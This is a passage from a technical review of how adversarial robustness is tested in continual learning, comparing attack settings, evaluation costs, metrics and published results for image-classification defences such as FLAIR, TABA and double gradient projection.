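Researchers have offered several explanations for why robustness is rarely tested. Their papers show that the conditions they describe exist, but none of them surveyed continual learning researchers about why they leave out attacks, so most claims about causes are inferences.

One explanation is that separate groups of researchers study continual learning and adversarial machine learning. According to Khan and colleagues, continual learning researchers concentrate on learning without forgetting, while adversarial machine learning researchers expose the weaknesses of standard algorithms. *SHIELD*, a 2026 paper on a defence for continual learners, calls the two areas "previously disjoint". *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) notes that most work on adversarial training assumes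 all the data is available from the start.

The many claims to be first support this explanation. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) say they are the first to study the subject. Yet they cite an early version of the tests by Khan and colleagues, and a 2022 paper that had already combined adversarial training with continual learning. Cho and colleagues then call the work of Bai and colleagues the only earlier study of the combination, and their own the first comprehensive one. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, by Mi, Tang and colleagues, credits Tianlong Chen and colleagues (2022) with the first attempt to preserve robustness. *SHIELD* calls the subject "unexplored in the literature", but soon afterwards describes the method of Ru and colleagues.

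Some papers make narrower claims to be first, which are easier to defend. Kim and Lee claim only to be the first to study attacks carried over from an earlier checkpoint, and they credit Khan and colleagues with first showing that continual learners are vulnerable. Kluss and Bunzel say they know of no earlier research on attacks aimed at plasticity, but *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* had reported a year earlier that its attacks reduced plasticity as well as stability. Researchers who believe they are first have no reason to look for an existing protocol, which may partly explain why the test settings differ so much.

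A second explanation is that the field treats forgetting as the main, or even only, problem. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025), the paper behind the *SAE* code, says that research on class-incremental learning focuses mainly on reducing forgetting. Khan and colleagues say the same of continual learning in general. Kluss and Bunzel found that even existing research on poisoning attacks focuses mostly on bringing forgetting back.

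This focus may also discourage defences, because adversarial training can make a method look worse on the usual metrics. In the experiments of Mi and colleagues, adding adversarial training to a replay method with 200 stored images lowered clean accuracy on Split-CIFAR10 from 48.8% to 28.2%. A comparison that reports only clean accuracy would show this drop but not the defended model's robustness.

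### Software built around clean accuracy

Continual learning libraries make the usual metrics easy to compute. Continuum's *Metrics* page lists accuracy, forward and backward transfer, remembering and forgetting. Renate, another library, has functions for average accuracy and forgetting. Results websites also emphasize these metrics. Wizwand's *continual learning* page, for example, ranks methods by accuracy or forgetting.

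Software is less clearly an obstacle to testing robustness. Kim and Lee built their attack study on *Avalanche*, a continual learning library from 2021, and Ru and colleagues used it to run several of their baselines. The usual formula for forgetting also gives robust forgetting if an evaluator enters accuracies on attacked images. The extra work is connecting an attack package, such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox listed in *Auto-ART*, to each checkpoint and checking that the two work together. That probably takes days for someone who knows both packages, and longer for someone who knows only one.

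### No agreed threat model

The most direct evidence comes from Sharshar and colleagues, who sort attacks on continual learners by budget (how much the attacker can change or control), visibility and impact. They find that papers rarely report all three together or in a standard way.

The disagreement is clearest in poisoning research. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* assumes an attacker who sees only the current task's data and knows nothing about the model or the other tasks. Kluss and Bunzel assume an attacker who has the data for at least one task and knows at least one label from another, possibly future, task. Four of their six attacks also require the model and the continual learning method, or a close copy of the model. On Split-CIFAR10, the first attacker could corrupt the frog images without knowing that trucks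 come next, while the second could choose trucks as the target. A defence that stops one attacker might not work against the other.

The lack of an agreed threat model may explain why poisoning tests differ, but it doesn't explain why most papers leave out even a basic evasion test. Researchers who alter test images already have a common starting point, a white-box attacker limited to $\epsilon=8/255$. *Auto-ART* describes this as the standard for CIFAR-10, and four of the seven studies below use that limit on photographs.

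### What a test costs

Each step of an attack such as PGD takes a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to the pixels. For $T$ tasks with $n$ test images each and an attack of $K$ steps, filling the whole matrix takes

$$N=K\cdot n\cdot\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

passes in each direction. Split-CIFAR100 usually has ten tasks of ten classes, with 100 test images per class, so $T=10$ and $n=1{,}000$. The matrix then has 55 cells, because the first checkpoint faces one task, the second faces two, and so on. That makes 55,000 attacked images per run, and a 20-step attack needs 1.1 million forward-and-backward passes.

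| Test on Split-CIFAR100 | Forward-and-backward passes |
|---|---|
| Final checkpoint only, 20 steps | 200,000 |
| Diagonal and last row, 20 steps | 380,000 |
| All 55 cells, 20 steps | 1.1 million |
| All 55 cells, 100 steps | 5.5 million |
| All 55 cells, 20 steps, six methods with five seeds each | 33 million |

The cells in the second row are enough to calculate robust backward transfer, but forgetting needs the others too.

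These numbers are small compared with the computation needed for training. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so one round of ordinary training on all ten tasks takes 50,000 forward-and-backward passes, excluding replayed images. Ru and colleagues train for 100 rounds, or 5 million passes, not counting the extra gradients their defence requires. Testing all 55 cells would add about 22% to those 5 million passes. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes eleven passes per image, ten for the attack and one to update the weights. For a model trained that way, the full test takes about as many passes as two rounds of training.

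AutoAttack can take far more computation. One of its components, Square Attack, may use all 5,000 queries on each image that survives the other three attacks. If a tenth of the 55,000 images survived, Square Attack alone could take 27.5 million forward passes. This may be why Cho and colleagues and Mi and colleagues report AutoAttack results for the final model but use PGD, which takes less computation, to measure how much robustness is lost over the course of training. *SHIELD* averages its AutoAttack results over two seeds and its other results over five. None of these papers gives computation as the reason.

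Elsewhere, Mi and colleagues write that "computational constraints" led them to combine their method with only two replay-and-defence baselines in the main experiments. This is direct evidence that limited compute restricts how many defences researchers train and compare. But limited compute is a weak reason to skip a 20-step test of a single trained model.

### Settings in seven published tests

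The seven studies below all alter test images. Three are better known by the names of their methods. Bai and colleagues' Task-Aware Boundary Augmentation (TABA) mixes pairs of old and new training images that are easy to attack. Cho and colleagues' FLAIR tries to preserve how the earlier model responded to small changes in an image. Ru and colleagues' Double Gradient Projection (DGP) restricts weight updates to directions that should disturb earlier tasks as little as possible.

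The first table covers what the models learned. In both tables, a dash marks a detail not checked for this comparison, and "not stated" means the paper doesn't give the detail.

| Study | Datasets, with number of tasks | Setting | Images in buffer | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Handwritten digits | All three | – | – |
| Bai and colleagues (TABA) | CIFAR-10 (5), CIFAR-100 (5) | Class-incremental | 2,000 | ResNet-18 |
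| Cho and colleagues (FLAIR) | Split-CIFAR10 (5), Split-CIFAR100 (10), Split-SVHN (5), Split-Tiny-ImageNet (10) | Class-incremental | None, 500 or 2,000 | ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 |
| Ru and colleagues (DGP) | Permuted MNIST, Rotated MNIST, Split-CIFAR100, Split-miniImageNet (10 each) | Task-incremental in effect | None for DGP | Fully connected network, AlexNet, ResNet-18 variant |
| Mi and colleagues | Split-CIFAR10 (5), Split-CIFAR100 (10), Split-Tiny-ImageNet | Class- and task-incremental | 200 or 5,120 on CIFAR-10; 500 or 2,000 on CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, vision transformer |
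| Kim and Lee | Split-MNIST (5), Split-CIFAR100 (10) | Class-incremental | Not stated | Fully connected network, ResNet variant |
| *SHIELD* | Same four as Ru and colleagues | Task-incremental in effect | None | Second network that generates the classifier's weights |

Split-SVHN uses photographs of house numbers, and Split-miniImageNet uses small photographs from ImageNet. The model uses some weights specific to each task, so it needs the task label for each image.

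The second table covers the attacks and how each study scored them:

| Study | Attacks | $\epsilon$ | PGD steps | Metric | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner | – | – | – | – |
| Bai and colleagues | PGD, AutoAttack | 8/255 | 7 | Robust accuracy | None available |
| Cho and colleagues | PGD, AutoAttack | 8/255 | 20 | Final robust accuracy, robust backward transfer | Public |
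| Ru and colleagues | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack | 2/255 to 4/255 on photos, 20/255 to 40/255 on digits | Not stated | Average robust accuracy, backward transfer | – |
| Mi and colleagues | PGD, AutoAttack | 8/255, stated for training | 20 | Final robust accuracy, forgetting | – |
| Kim and Lee | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack | 8/255 on photos, 0.3 on digits | 10 on photos, 40 on digits | Attack success rate | Public |
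| *SHIELD* | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack | As in Ru and colleagues | 100 | Average robust accuracy | Has a repository |

No two rows in the table match completely. Cho and colleagues and Mi and colleagues ran the most similar tests, using the same network, attack and number of steps in the class-incremental setting. Papers outside the table add more variety. For example, *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) builds its own sequence of six language tasks, from detecting anger in tweets to writing headlines.

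Bai and colleagues divide CIFAR-100 into five tasks of 20 classes, while the other studies of that dataset use ten tasks of ten. In the class-incremental setting, a model that correctly classifies only images from the newest task can reach 20% accuracy overall with five tasks, but only 10% with ten.

Kim and Lee's attack success rate also differs from robust accuracy. It is the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after the attack. If a model classifies 40% of clean images correctly and the attack succeeds on 80% of those, its robust accuracy is 8%. A model that classifies only 10% of clean images correctly has the same robust accuracy if the attack succeeds on 20% of those. A reader can convert one metric into the other only if the paper also reports clean accuracy on the same images.

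Ru and colleagues let some attacks change the image more than others. On Split-CIFAR100, the limit is 2/255 for AutoAttack and apparently 4/255 for PGD. AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, but one of their baselines, the replay method GEM, scored 21.2% under AutoAttack and only 19.4% under PGD, probably because AutoAttack's limit was half as large.

They also explain that they used smaller limits than usual because, at typical sizes, every method they tried lost much of its robustness after two or three more tasks. They reduced the limits until DGP's advantage became visible. This choice is understandable, since a test that every method fails can't rank them. But the limits therefore depended on the results, and the scores are weak evidence of how DGP would do at 8/255.

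### One method, several scores

The effect on published numbers is clearest for a method that two groups both tested. Experience replay with adversarial training attacks both the new images and the stored ones during training. These are its results on class-incremental Split-CIFAR10, in percent, with the same type of network and a 20-step PGD attack:

| Images in buffer | Study | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
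|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Mi and colleagues | 28.18 | 17.86 |
| 500 | Cho and colleagues | 32.77 | 17.99 |
| 2,000 | Cho and colleagues | 52.03 | 24.23 |
| 5,120 | Mi and colleagues | 61.88 | 27.28 |

A new defence with 26% robust accuracy would score above this baseline in one paper and below it in the other. Mi and colleagues got 15.65% from adversarial training with no buffer or other protection against forgetting, so the 200 stored images behind the lowest scores added only about two points.

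Buffer size probably explains most of the spread, because the two groups nearly agree when their buffers match. On Split-CIFAR100, with 500 stored images, Mi and colleagues report 5.66% robust accuracy and Cho and colleagues report 5.43%. With 2,000 images, the figures are 7.20% and 7.00%. Separate groups can therefore get similar results when they use the same main settings, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a benchmark.

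It doesn't work for every method, though. Both groups also combined adversarial training with DER++, a replay method that stores the model's earlier outputs along with the images. On Split-CIFAR10, Mi and colleagues reached 45.4% clean accuracy with 200 stored images, while Cho and colleagues reached 27.8% with 2,000. A larger buffer should help, so something else must differ, perhaps the tuning or how each group added the attacks.

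TABA shows what happens when the code is missing. Cho and colleagues wanted to compare FLAIR with it but found neither code nor full training details, so they rebuilt it from the paper. Both groups also tested iCaRL with adversarial training, the baseline that TABA extends. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 in five tasks, with 2,000 stored images and a ResNet-18 network, in percent under AutoAttack:

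| Method | Bai and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL with adversarial training | 16.71 | 25.87 |
| TABA | 19.74 | 24.18 |

In the original paper, TABA improves on its baseline by about three points, but the rebuilt version does slightly worse than its baseline. The two baselines also differ by nine points, even though the main settings match. Bai and colleagues mix each pair of images in nearly equal parts, with a weight between 0.45 and 0.55. The rebuilt version scored only 18.45% at a weight of 0.5, and the 24.18% in the table comes from a weight of 0, which means no mixing. Cho and colleagues conclude that mixing has no significant benefit. They may be right, but without the original code nobody can rule out a mistake in the reconstruction.

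*SHIELD*'s comparison with DGP has a similar problem. Its tables reprint Ru and colleagues' results for DGP and the other baselines next to new results for *SHIELD*. Ru and colleagues don't give the number of PGD steps, so *SHIELD* uses 100, and the two sets of PGD results may come from attacks of different strength. If Ru and colleagues used fewer steps, *SHIELD* was probably tested against the stronger attack, so the mismatch is unlikely to explain its lead of about 15 points on Split-CIFAR100.

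The reprinted figures also reveal a probable error. For Split-CIFAR100, Ru and colleagues list higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean images for all eight methods. Ordinary sequential training, for example, gets 46.5% on attacked images and 19.4% on clean ones. Swapped headings are the most likely explanation, because a working attack should not raise accuracy and *SHIELD* prints the two columns the other way round. But Ru and colleagues also write that DGP is slightly worse than a related method on clean images, which is true only with the headings as printed. Anyone using these figures should ask the authors which column is which.

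## Measuring robust accuracy after every task

After every task, the evaluator attacks the test images at that checkpoint and records the robust accuracy in a second matrix with the same layout as the clean-accuracy matrix.

### Filling the second matrix

For Split-CIFAR10 or a similar benchmark, the procedure is:

1. Before looking at any results, write down the attack, the norm, $\epsilon$, the number of steps and restarts, and whether the attacker knows which task an image comes from.
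2. Run the usual clean evaluation, keeping every checkpoint and a record of which images it classified correctly.
3. For checkpoint $i$, attack every image from tasks 1 to $i$ that it classified correctly, computing each perturbation on that same checkpoint.
4. For each task, count the images that the checkpoint still classifies correctly and divide by the number of all test images in the task. The results fill row $i$ of the robust matrix.
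5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every checkpoint, and the whole run for every seed. Publish both matrices.

Images that the model gets wrong without an attack also count as failures in robust accuracy, so no cell in the robust matrix can be higher than the same cell in the clean matrix. A higher value means there is a mistake.

The attack has to use the same outputs as the scorer. Suppose the task is to distinguish birds from cats, the model has ten outputs, and the evaluator tells the model which task it is. An attack on all ten outputs may use its whole perturbation to make a cat look like a truck. The scorer compares only the bird and cat outputs and counts the photo as robust, although an attack on those two outputs might have changed the prediction to bird.

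In the class-incremental setting, the evaluator also has to report which outputs exist at each checkpoint. Mi and colleagues create the outputs for all classes at the start, so an attack after task 1 can push an airplane image towards "truck", a class the model hasn't been trained on yet. If the model adds outputs as tasks arrive, the only possible wrong label for that image after task 1 is "automobile", the other class in the task.

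Attacking fewer images saves time but makes each cell less certain. Each Split-CIFAR10 task has 2,000 test images, so a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. With 200 images, the standard error is about 3.5 points. Every checkpoint should be tested on the same images, however many are used, so that differences between rows come from the model.

### Two numbers from the robust matrix

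Let $A_{i,j}$ be the robust accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. The two main metrics are the same as for clean accuracy:

$$\text{Robust average accuracy}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}A_{T,j}$$

$$\text{Robust backward transfer}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(A_{T,j}-A_{j,j}\right)$$

Cho and colleagues use this definition of robust backward transfer. Here are the invented clean accuracies from the earlier example, each followed by an invented robust accuracy:

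| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95 / 50 | | |
| Task 2 | 80 / 15 | 94 / 48 | |
| Task 3 | 70 / 5 | 85 / 12 | 93 / 47 |

Robust average accuracy is $(5+12+47)/3=21.3$, and robust backward transfer is $\big((5-50)+(12-48)\big)/2=-40.5$. On clean data, the same model has an average accuracy of 82.7 and a backward transfer of −17. Robust accuracy on task 1 can fall to 5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because an attacker pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

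Both matrices together also show why robust accuracy fell. After task 1, the model classified 95 of every 100 clean images correctly, and the attack succeeded on 45 of those, or 47%. After task 3, the model classified only 70 correctly, and the attack succeeded on 65 of those, or 93%. If the success rate had stayed at 47%, ordinary forgetting would have lowered robust accuracy only to about 37%. So about 13 points of the 45-point fall come from ordinary forgetting, and the other 32 come from the attack succeeding more often on images that the model still classifies correctly without it.

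Many papers publish only the two summary numbers. A reader can still recover the average of the diagonal, which is the robust accuracy on each task just after the model learned it:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}A_{j,j}=\text{robust average accuracy}-\frac{T-1}{T}\times\text{robust backward transfer}$$

In the example, this gives $21.3+\tfrac{2}{3}\times40.5=48.3$, the mean of 50, 48 and 47. The formula works only if both numbers come from the same attack and all tasks are weighted equally.

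### Why zero forgetting can be a bad result

A model that fails on every attacked image at every checkpoint has a robust matrix full of zeros:

| Model | Just after learning | Robust average accuracy | Robust backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 48.3 | 21.3 | −40.5 |
| Never robust | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second model never had any robustness to lose, so it scores perfectly on backward transfer and gets a perfect 0 on Chaudhry and colleagues' forgetting measure.

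Something close to this happens in real experiments. Mi and colleagues trained a replay method on class-incremental Split-CIFAR10 with 200 stored images. Without a defence, its robust accuracy was 0.27% and its robust forgetting was 12.60 points. With adversarial training, robust accuracy rose to 17.86%, but robust forgetting rose to 69.58 points. The defended model lost more because it had reached higher robust accuracy on earlier tasks. To fall by 69.58 points, its best robust accuracy on the first four tasks must have averaged at least 69.58%.

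They also tested a defence called SCORE with the same buffer. It had the lowest robust forgetting in their comparison, 18.96 points, which they printed in bold as the best result. But its robust accuracy was only 2.40%, so selecting a defence by robust forgetting alone would have meant choosing one that barely works.

Robust forgetting is useful for comparing models that were similarly robust when they first learned each task. Otherwise, a report should give robust average accuracy first and put the diagonal (robust accuracy on each task right after learning it) next to the forgetting score.

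### How robust are undefended models?

Khan and colleagues ran the broadest test of ordinary continual learning methods, covering eight methods in the three settings with 20 seeds per experiment. They trained on handwritten digits, using the code and configuration from *Three scenarios for continual learning*. They concluded that an attacker can make a model misclassify images from any task.

Their tables are hard to use because it isn't clear what the numbers mean. In the captions, Khan and colleagues describe the attack columns as reductions in average accuracy. Some entries make sense only as the accuracy that remained. These four, in percent, are for untargeted attacks:

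| Method, setting and attack | Clean accuracy | Printed figure | Accuracy left if the figure is a reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, task-incremental, FGSM | 98.5 | 23.6 | 74.9 |
| EWC Online, task-incremental, Carlini-Wagner | 98.2 | 98.6 | −0.4 |
| EWC, domain-incremental, FGSM | 78.6 | 0.0 | 78.6 |
| iCaRL, class-incremental, FGSM | 90.4 | 0.5 | 89.9 |

The last two figures are almost certainly the accuracies remaining after the attack. If they were reductions, FGSM would have had almost no effect on either model, which would contradict the paper's conclusion. The figure for EWC Online, a variant of EWC, can't be a reduction either, because it exceeds the model's accuracy before the attack, although the excess is small enough that it could be a slip.

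The rest of the task-incremental table fits the captions better. EWC's figures are 23.6 for FGSM, 63.1 for PGD and 98.5 for Carlini-Wagner. These make sense as reductions in accuracy, since one would expect the two multi-step attacks to do more damage than single-step FGSM. If they were remaining accuracies, FGSM would have done the most damage and Carlini-Wagner none. The tables may therefore mix two quantities. EWC's accuracy under FGSM with task labels could be about 75% or about 24%, and finding out which would require the raw results or clarification from the researchers.

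Khan and colleagues also leave the data for the domain-incremental test ambiguous, describing it once as permuted MNIST and once as two tasks of five digits each. Their finding that older tasks are easier to attack comes from separate plots of accuracy by task, not from these tables, which average over tasks.

The results on photographs are clearer. Bai and colleagues trained iCaRL on CIFAR-10 in five tasks, and it classified 67.17% of clean images correctly but only 1.00% after a PGD attack. Together with the 0.27% for replay, this suggests that undefended continual learners have almost no robustness at the usual limit. The same is true of models trained on all the data at once. Mi and colleagues trained an undefended model this way on CIFAR-10, and its robust accuracy was 0.00%.

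### What adversarial training adds and costs

The fuller results from Mi and colleagues show how much of the benefit of adversarial training survives when tasks arrive in sequence. These are their class-incremental accuracies on Split-CIFAR10, in percent and averaged over three seeds:

| Training | Stored images | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Robust, undefended | Robust, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
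| In sequence, no protection | None | 19.66 | 19.34 | 5.17 | 15.65 |
| In sequence, with replay | 200 | 48.80 | 28.18 | 0.27 | 17.86 |
| In sequence, with replay | 5,120 | 83.34 | 61.88 | 0.08 | 27.28 |
| All data together | – | 91.81 | 79.33 | 0.00 | 50.93 |

The bottom row gives the robust accuracy that the same network and defence reach without the limits of continual learning. Replay with 200 images reaches about a third of that accuracy. Even with 5,120 images, about a tenth of the training set, it reaches just over half of it.

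Adversarial training improves robustness less in a continual learner than in a model trained once, and it also reduces clean accuracy more. Clean accuracy falls by 12.5 points when the model trains on all the data together, but by 20.6 points when it trains in sequence with 200 stored images and by 21.5 with 5,120.

Whether robustness fades faster than clean accuracy depends on the setting. For replay with adversarial training, Mi and colleagues measured this much forgetting, in percentage points:

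| Setting | Stored images | Clean forgetting | Robust forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 200 | 80.58 | 69.58 |
| Class-incremental | 5,120 | 37.72 | 41.66 |
| Task-incremental | 200 | 10.23 | 36.89 |
| Task-incremental | 5,120 | 2.56 | 19.34 |

In the class-incremental setting with a small buffer, the model stops recognizing most of the old classes, so its robust accuracy on them falls too. With task labels, the model can still tell most birds from cats, but adversarial attacks fool it much more easily than before. Clean accuracy shows very little of this loss. With 5,120 stored images, clean forgetting is under three points, while robust forgetting is more than seven times as large.

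TABA, a method by Bai and colleagues, is meant to make better use of the stored images. During adversarial training, it marks the images that the model misclassified under attack in the previous round, which probably lie near the boundary between two classes. It then blends a marked image from an old task with one from the new task, and blends their labels too. The blended images should keep the boundary between old and new classes from shifting.

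In the original experiments, TABA improved robust accuracy under PGD only slightly over iCaRL plus adversarial training, from 36.83% to 38.41% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.67% to 18.71% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy rose by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 but fell by 1.5 on CIFAR-100. When Bai and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into tasks of unequal size, from 5 to 45 classes, robust accuracy rose from 17.49% to 18.72%. Cho and colleagues could not reproduce TABA's advantage on CIFAR-10, so gains of one or two points are weak evidence that the blending helps.

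Bai and colleagues report robustness at each stage only as one number for all the classes seen so far, which hides how much robustness the model lost on each earlier task.

### Why altered images speed up forgetting

Adversarial training made replay forget clean images faster as well. With 200 stored images in the class-incremental setting, clean forgetting rose from 60.00 to 80.58 points. Mi and colleagues explain this through the way training treats wrong answers. Let $h_k$ be the model's score for class $k$ before the scores become probabilities, and let $f_k$ be the resulting probability. For an image whose correct class is $y$, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

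$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_k}=f_k(x)\qquad\text{for every } k\neq y .$$

Training lowers the score of each wrong class in proportion to the probability that the model currently gives it. Suppose a model learning task 3 gives "cat" a probability of 0.05 on a clean photo of a dog. The attack makes wrong answers more likely and might raise this probability to 0.60, so training on the altered photo would push the cat score down twelve times as hard. Cats belong to task 2, so only the few cats in the buffer push the score back up.

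To check this, Mi and colleagues measured gradients during training and found that altered images produced larger ones than clean images did. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a gradient's size combines the effects on all classes, old and new.

Their remedy gives more direct evidence. During training, it subtracts a correction from each score, with a larger correction for old classes than for current ones. Old classes then get lower probabilities on the new task's images, and training pushes their scores down less. Mi and colleagues tested this with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the outputs for a clean image and its altered version. They then added two further changes. One stores only images that a ten-step attack fools in fewer than five of its steps, and the other extends the correction to classes that the model has not seen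 yet. With 200 stored images, the results were:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean forgetting | Robust forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with TRADES | 22.42 | 15.72 | 77.25 | 64.95 |
| With corrected scores | 37.88 | 18.58 | 21.76 | 21.77 |
| Also with selected images | 37.45 | 19.81 | 10.29 | 9.61 |
| Also with correction for future classes | 43.34 | 19.85 | 33.40 | 30.78 |

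Correcting the scores removed about two thirds of the forgetting, which strongly supports the explanation. But robust accuracy rose by less than three points, so most of the drop in forgetting came from the model gaining less robustness in the first place.

The last two rows have almost the same robust accuracy, but the final version has three times the robust forgetting. Mi and colleagues still preferred the final version because it learns new tasks better, and its clean accuracy is six points higher. The full method helped less with standard adversarial training, where robust accuracy rose from 17.86% to 18.40% with 200 stored images and from 27.28% to 31.31% with 5,120. They blame gradient obfuscation, which concerns how well attacks work during training, for part of the remaining gap to joint training.

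### FLAIR: separate outputs and a flat loss

Cho and colleagues describe the same conflict but avoid it differently. When FLAIR learns a new task, it applies the classification loss only to the outputs for the new classes. For an altered photo of a dog, this loss includes the "dog" and "deer" outputs but not "cat", which is from an earlier task. A second loss term keeps the outputs for the old classes close to those of the previous checkpoint on the same altered photo.

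FLAIR's third term concerns flatness. The loss is flat around an image if small changes to the pixels hardly affect it. Adversarial training makes the loss flatter around the training images, which leaves an attacker less to exploit. Cho and colleagues found that this flatness disappears for old tasks as the model learns new ones. They measured the change with a score called gradient forgetting:

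$$\text{GF}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i}\big\|\nabla f_T(x)-\nabla f_i(x)\big\|_2$$

Here $f_i$ is the model after task $i$, $D_i$ is the test data for that task, and the gradients show how the outputs change with each pixel. A higher score means the final model's gradients on old test images differ more from those of the checkpoint saved just after that task. A corresponding score uses second derivatives, which describe curvature.

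Computing these derivatives during training would take too long. FLAIR instead uses the difference between the outputs for an altered image and the clean original. For a small perturbation $\delta$, this difference is approximately

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx\nabla f(x)^{\top}\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H(x)\,\delta ,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives. If the old and new models have the same difference, their slopes and curvatures in the direction of the attack should be similar. FLAIR therefore penalizes any gap between the two differences. It can do this only on images that it still has, which are those of the current task and any in the buffer.

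On Split-CIFAR10 without a buffer, gradient forgetting was 1.641 for adversarial training alone, 0.964 for FLAIR without the flatness term and 0.582 for the full method. Adding the flatness term raised robust accuracy from 16.60% to 18.42% and improved robust backward transfer from −28.41 to −22.09. The term clearly helps preserve the gradients, but it improves final robustness only modestly.

The main results on Split-CIFAR10 are below, in percent or percentage points. FLAIR+ is FLAIR with stronger random changes to the training images, such as shifts in colour. The last column comes from the formula above for the diagonal.

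| Method | Stored images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust backward transfer | Robust accuracy just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | None | 18.98 | 16.30 | −72.36 | 74.2 |
| FLAIR | None | 43.64 | 18.42 | −22.09 | 36.1 |
| FLAIR+ | None | 44.22 | 22.42 | −24.66 | 42.1 |
| Adversarial training alone | 2,000 | 52.73 | 24.34 | −59.35 | 71.8 |
| iCaRL with adversarial training | 2,000 | 57.78 | 27.29 | −13.51 | 38.1 |
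| FLAIR | 2,000 | 63.81 | 30.28 | −12.08 | 39.9 |
| FLAIR+ | 2,000 | 61.29 | 33.35 | −12.49 | 43.3 |

Adversarial training alone, without a buffer, produces a model that is accurate only on the last task. Its clean accuracy is 18.98%, just under the 20% possible from the last task alone. Its average robust accuracy is 16.30%, which means 81.5% on the last task if it is zero on the first four. Cho and colleagues found the same forgetting on Split-CIFAR100, where most of the methods they compared lost all accuracy on task 1 after training on later tasks.

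This model's average robust accuracy is only about two points below FLAIR's, although FLAIR classifies more than twice as many clean images correctly. The average can't show whether a model is slightly robust on every task or very robust on one. For example, an average of 16% on a five-task benchmark may mean that the model has kept nothing from earlier tasks. A paper should therefore print the whole last row of the robust matrix.

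Backward transfer, by contrast, exaggerates the difference. FLAIR's score is 50 points better, but it starts from a much lower accuracy, 36.1% compared with 74.2%. The lower start doesn't necessarily mean that FLAIR learns badly, because a model that has forgotten all earlier classes effectively chooses between two answers on each new task, whereas FLAIR has to choose among up to ten. FLAIR's real advantage is somewhere between the 2 points in average accuracy and the 50 points in backward transfer.

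FLAIR's lead over adversarial training alone is larger on Split-CIFAR100. Without a buffer, FLAIR had a robust accuracy of 11.02%, compared with 4.82% for adversarial training alone. With 2,000 stored images, the figures were 17.04% and 7.33%. The leads seem unlikely to be due to chance, since four runs of FLAIR on Split-CIFAR10 with different seeds gave robust accuracies between 18.02% and 18.84%. But even FLAIR+ with a buffer reaches 33.35% on CIFAR-10, about two thirds of the 50.93% that Mi and colleagues got from joint training with the same type of network.

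### Double gradient projection

Ru and colleagues protect robustness by restricting how the weights can change, without storing any old images. Their method, DGP, extends an earlier one called Gradient Projection Memory (GPM). Suppose a layer receives the inputs $X^l$ when the network processes images from an old task, and let $\Delta W^l$ be the change in the layer's weights during later training. The layer's output for the old images stays the same if

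$$X^l\,\Delta W^l=0 .$$

For example, if the old images only ever activate the first of a neuron's two inputs, training can change the second weight freely but has to leave the first alone. GPM applies this rule to every layer, which protects clean accuracy. DGP adds a second rule:

$$\frac{\partial X^l}{\partial X}\,\Delta W^l=0$$

Here $X$ is the old images, so the derivative shows how the layer's inputs respond to changes in the pixels. If both rules hold in every layer, the network gives the same outputs for old images and responds the same way to small changes in them, which preserves any smoothness that a defence created around those images.

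Enforcing the rules exactly for every old image would soon leave the network unable to learn new tasks. After each task, DGP therefore stores only the directions that matter most for each rule. During later training, it removes the part of every weight update that lies along a stored direction. To save computation, it also sums the derivatives over all pixels, which protects the total response to the pixels but not the response to each one. The pixel derivatives depend on the network's first layer, so applying the method strictly would require freezing that layer after task 1. Ru and colleagues found that this seriously harmed later learning, so they gave each task its own first layer instead.

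DGP needs a separate defence to create the smoothness that it preserves. Ru and colleagues mainly used a penalty on how quickly the loss changes with the pixels. On permuted MNIST with ten tasks and five seeds, they got these results, in percent or percentage points:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Clean backward transfer | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Backward transfer under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
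| No protection against forgetting | 36.8 | −66 | 14.1 | −75 |
| EWC | 84.9 | −12 | 39.4 | −47 |
| GEM | 96.4 | −1 | 12.1 | −73 |
| GPM | 97.2 | −1 | 70.4 | −11 |
| DGP | 97.6 | −1 | 81.6 | −1 |

The bottom three methods have nearly identical accuracy on clean images, but their accuracy under attack ranges from 12.1% to 81.6%. GEM kept almost all of its clean accuracy on old tasks but lost almost all of its robustness. GPM kept much more of its robustness even though it wasn't designed to resist attacks, perhaps because keeping outputs stable also makes them less sensitive to pixel changes.

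Some defences also interfere with protection against forgetting. Synaptic Intelligence, a weight-penalty method similar to EWC, reached 36.9% clean accuracy here, compared with 36.8% for no protection against forgetting. Ru and colleagues suggest that the penalties used by defences and by methods that prevent forgetting can push the weights in different directions.

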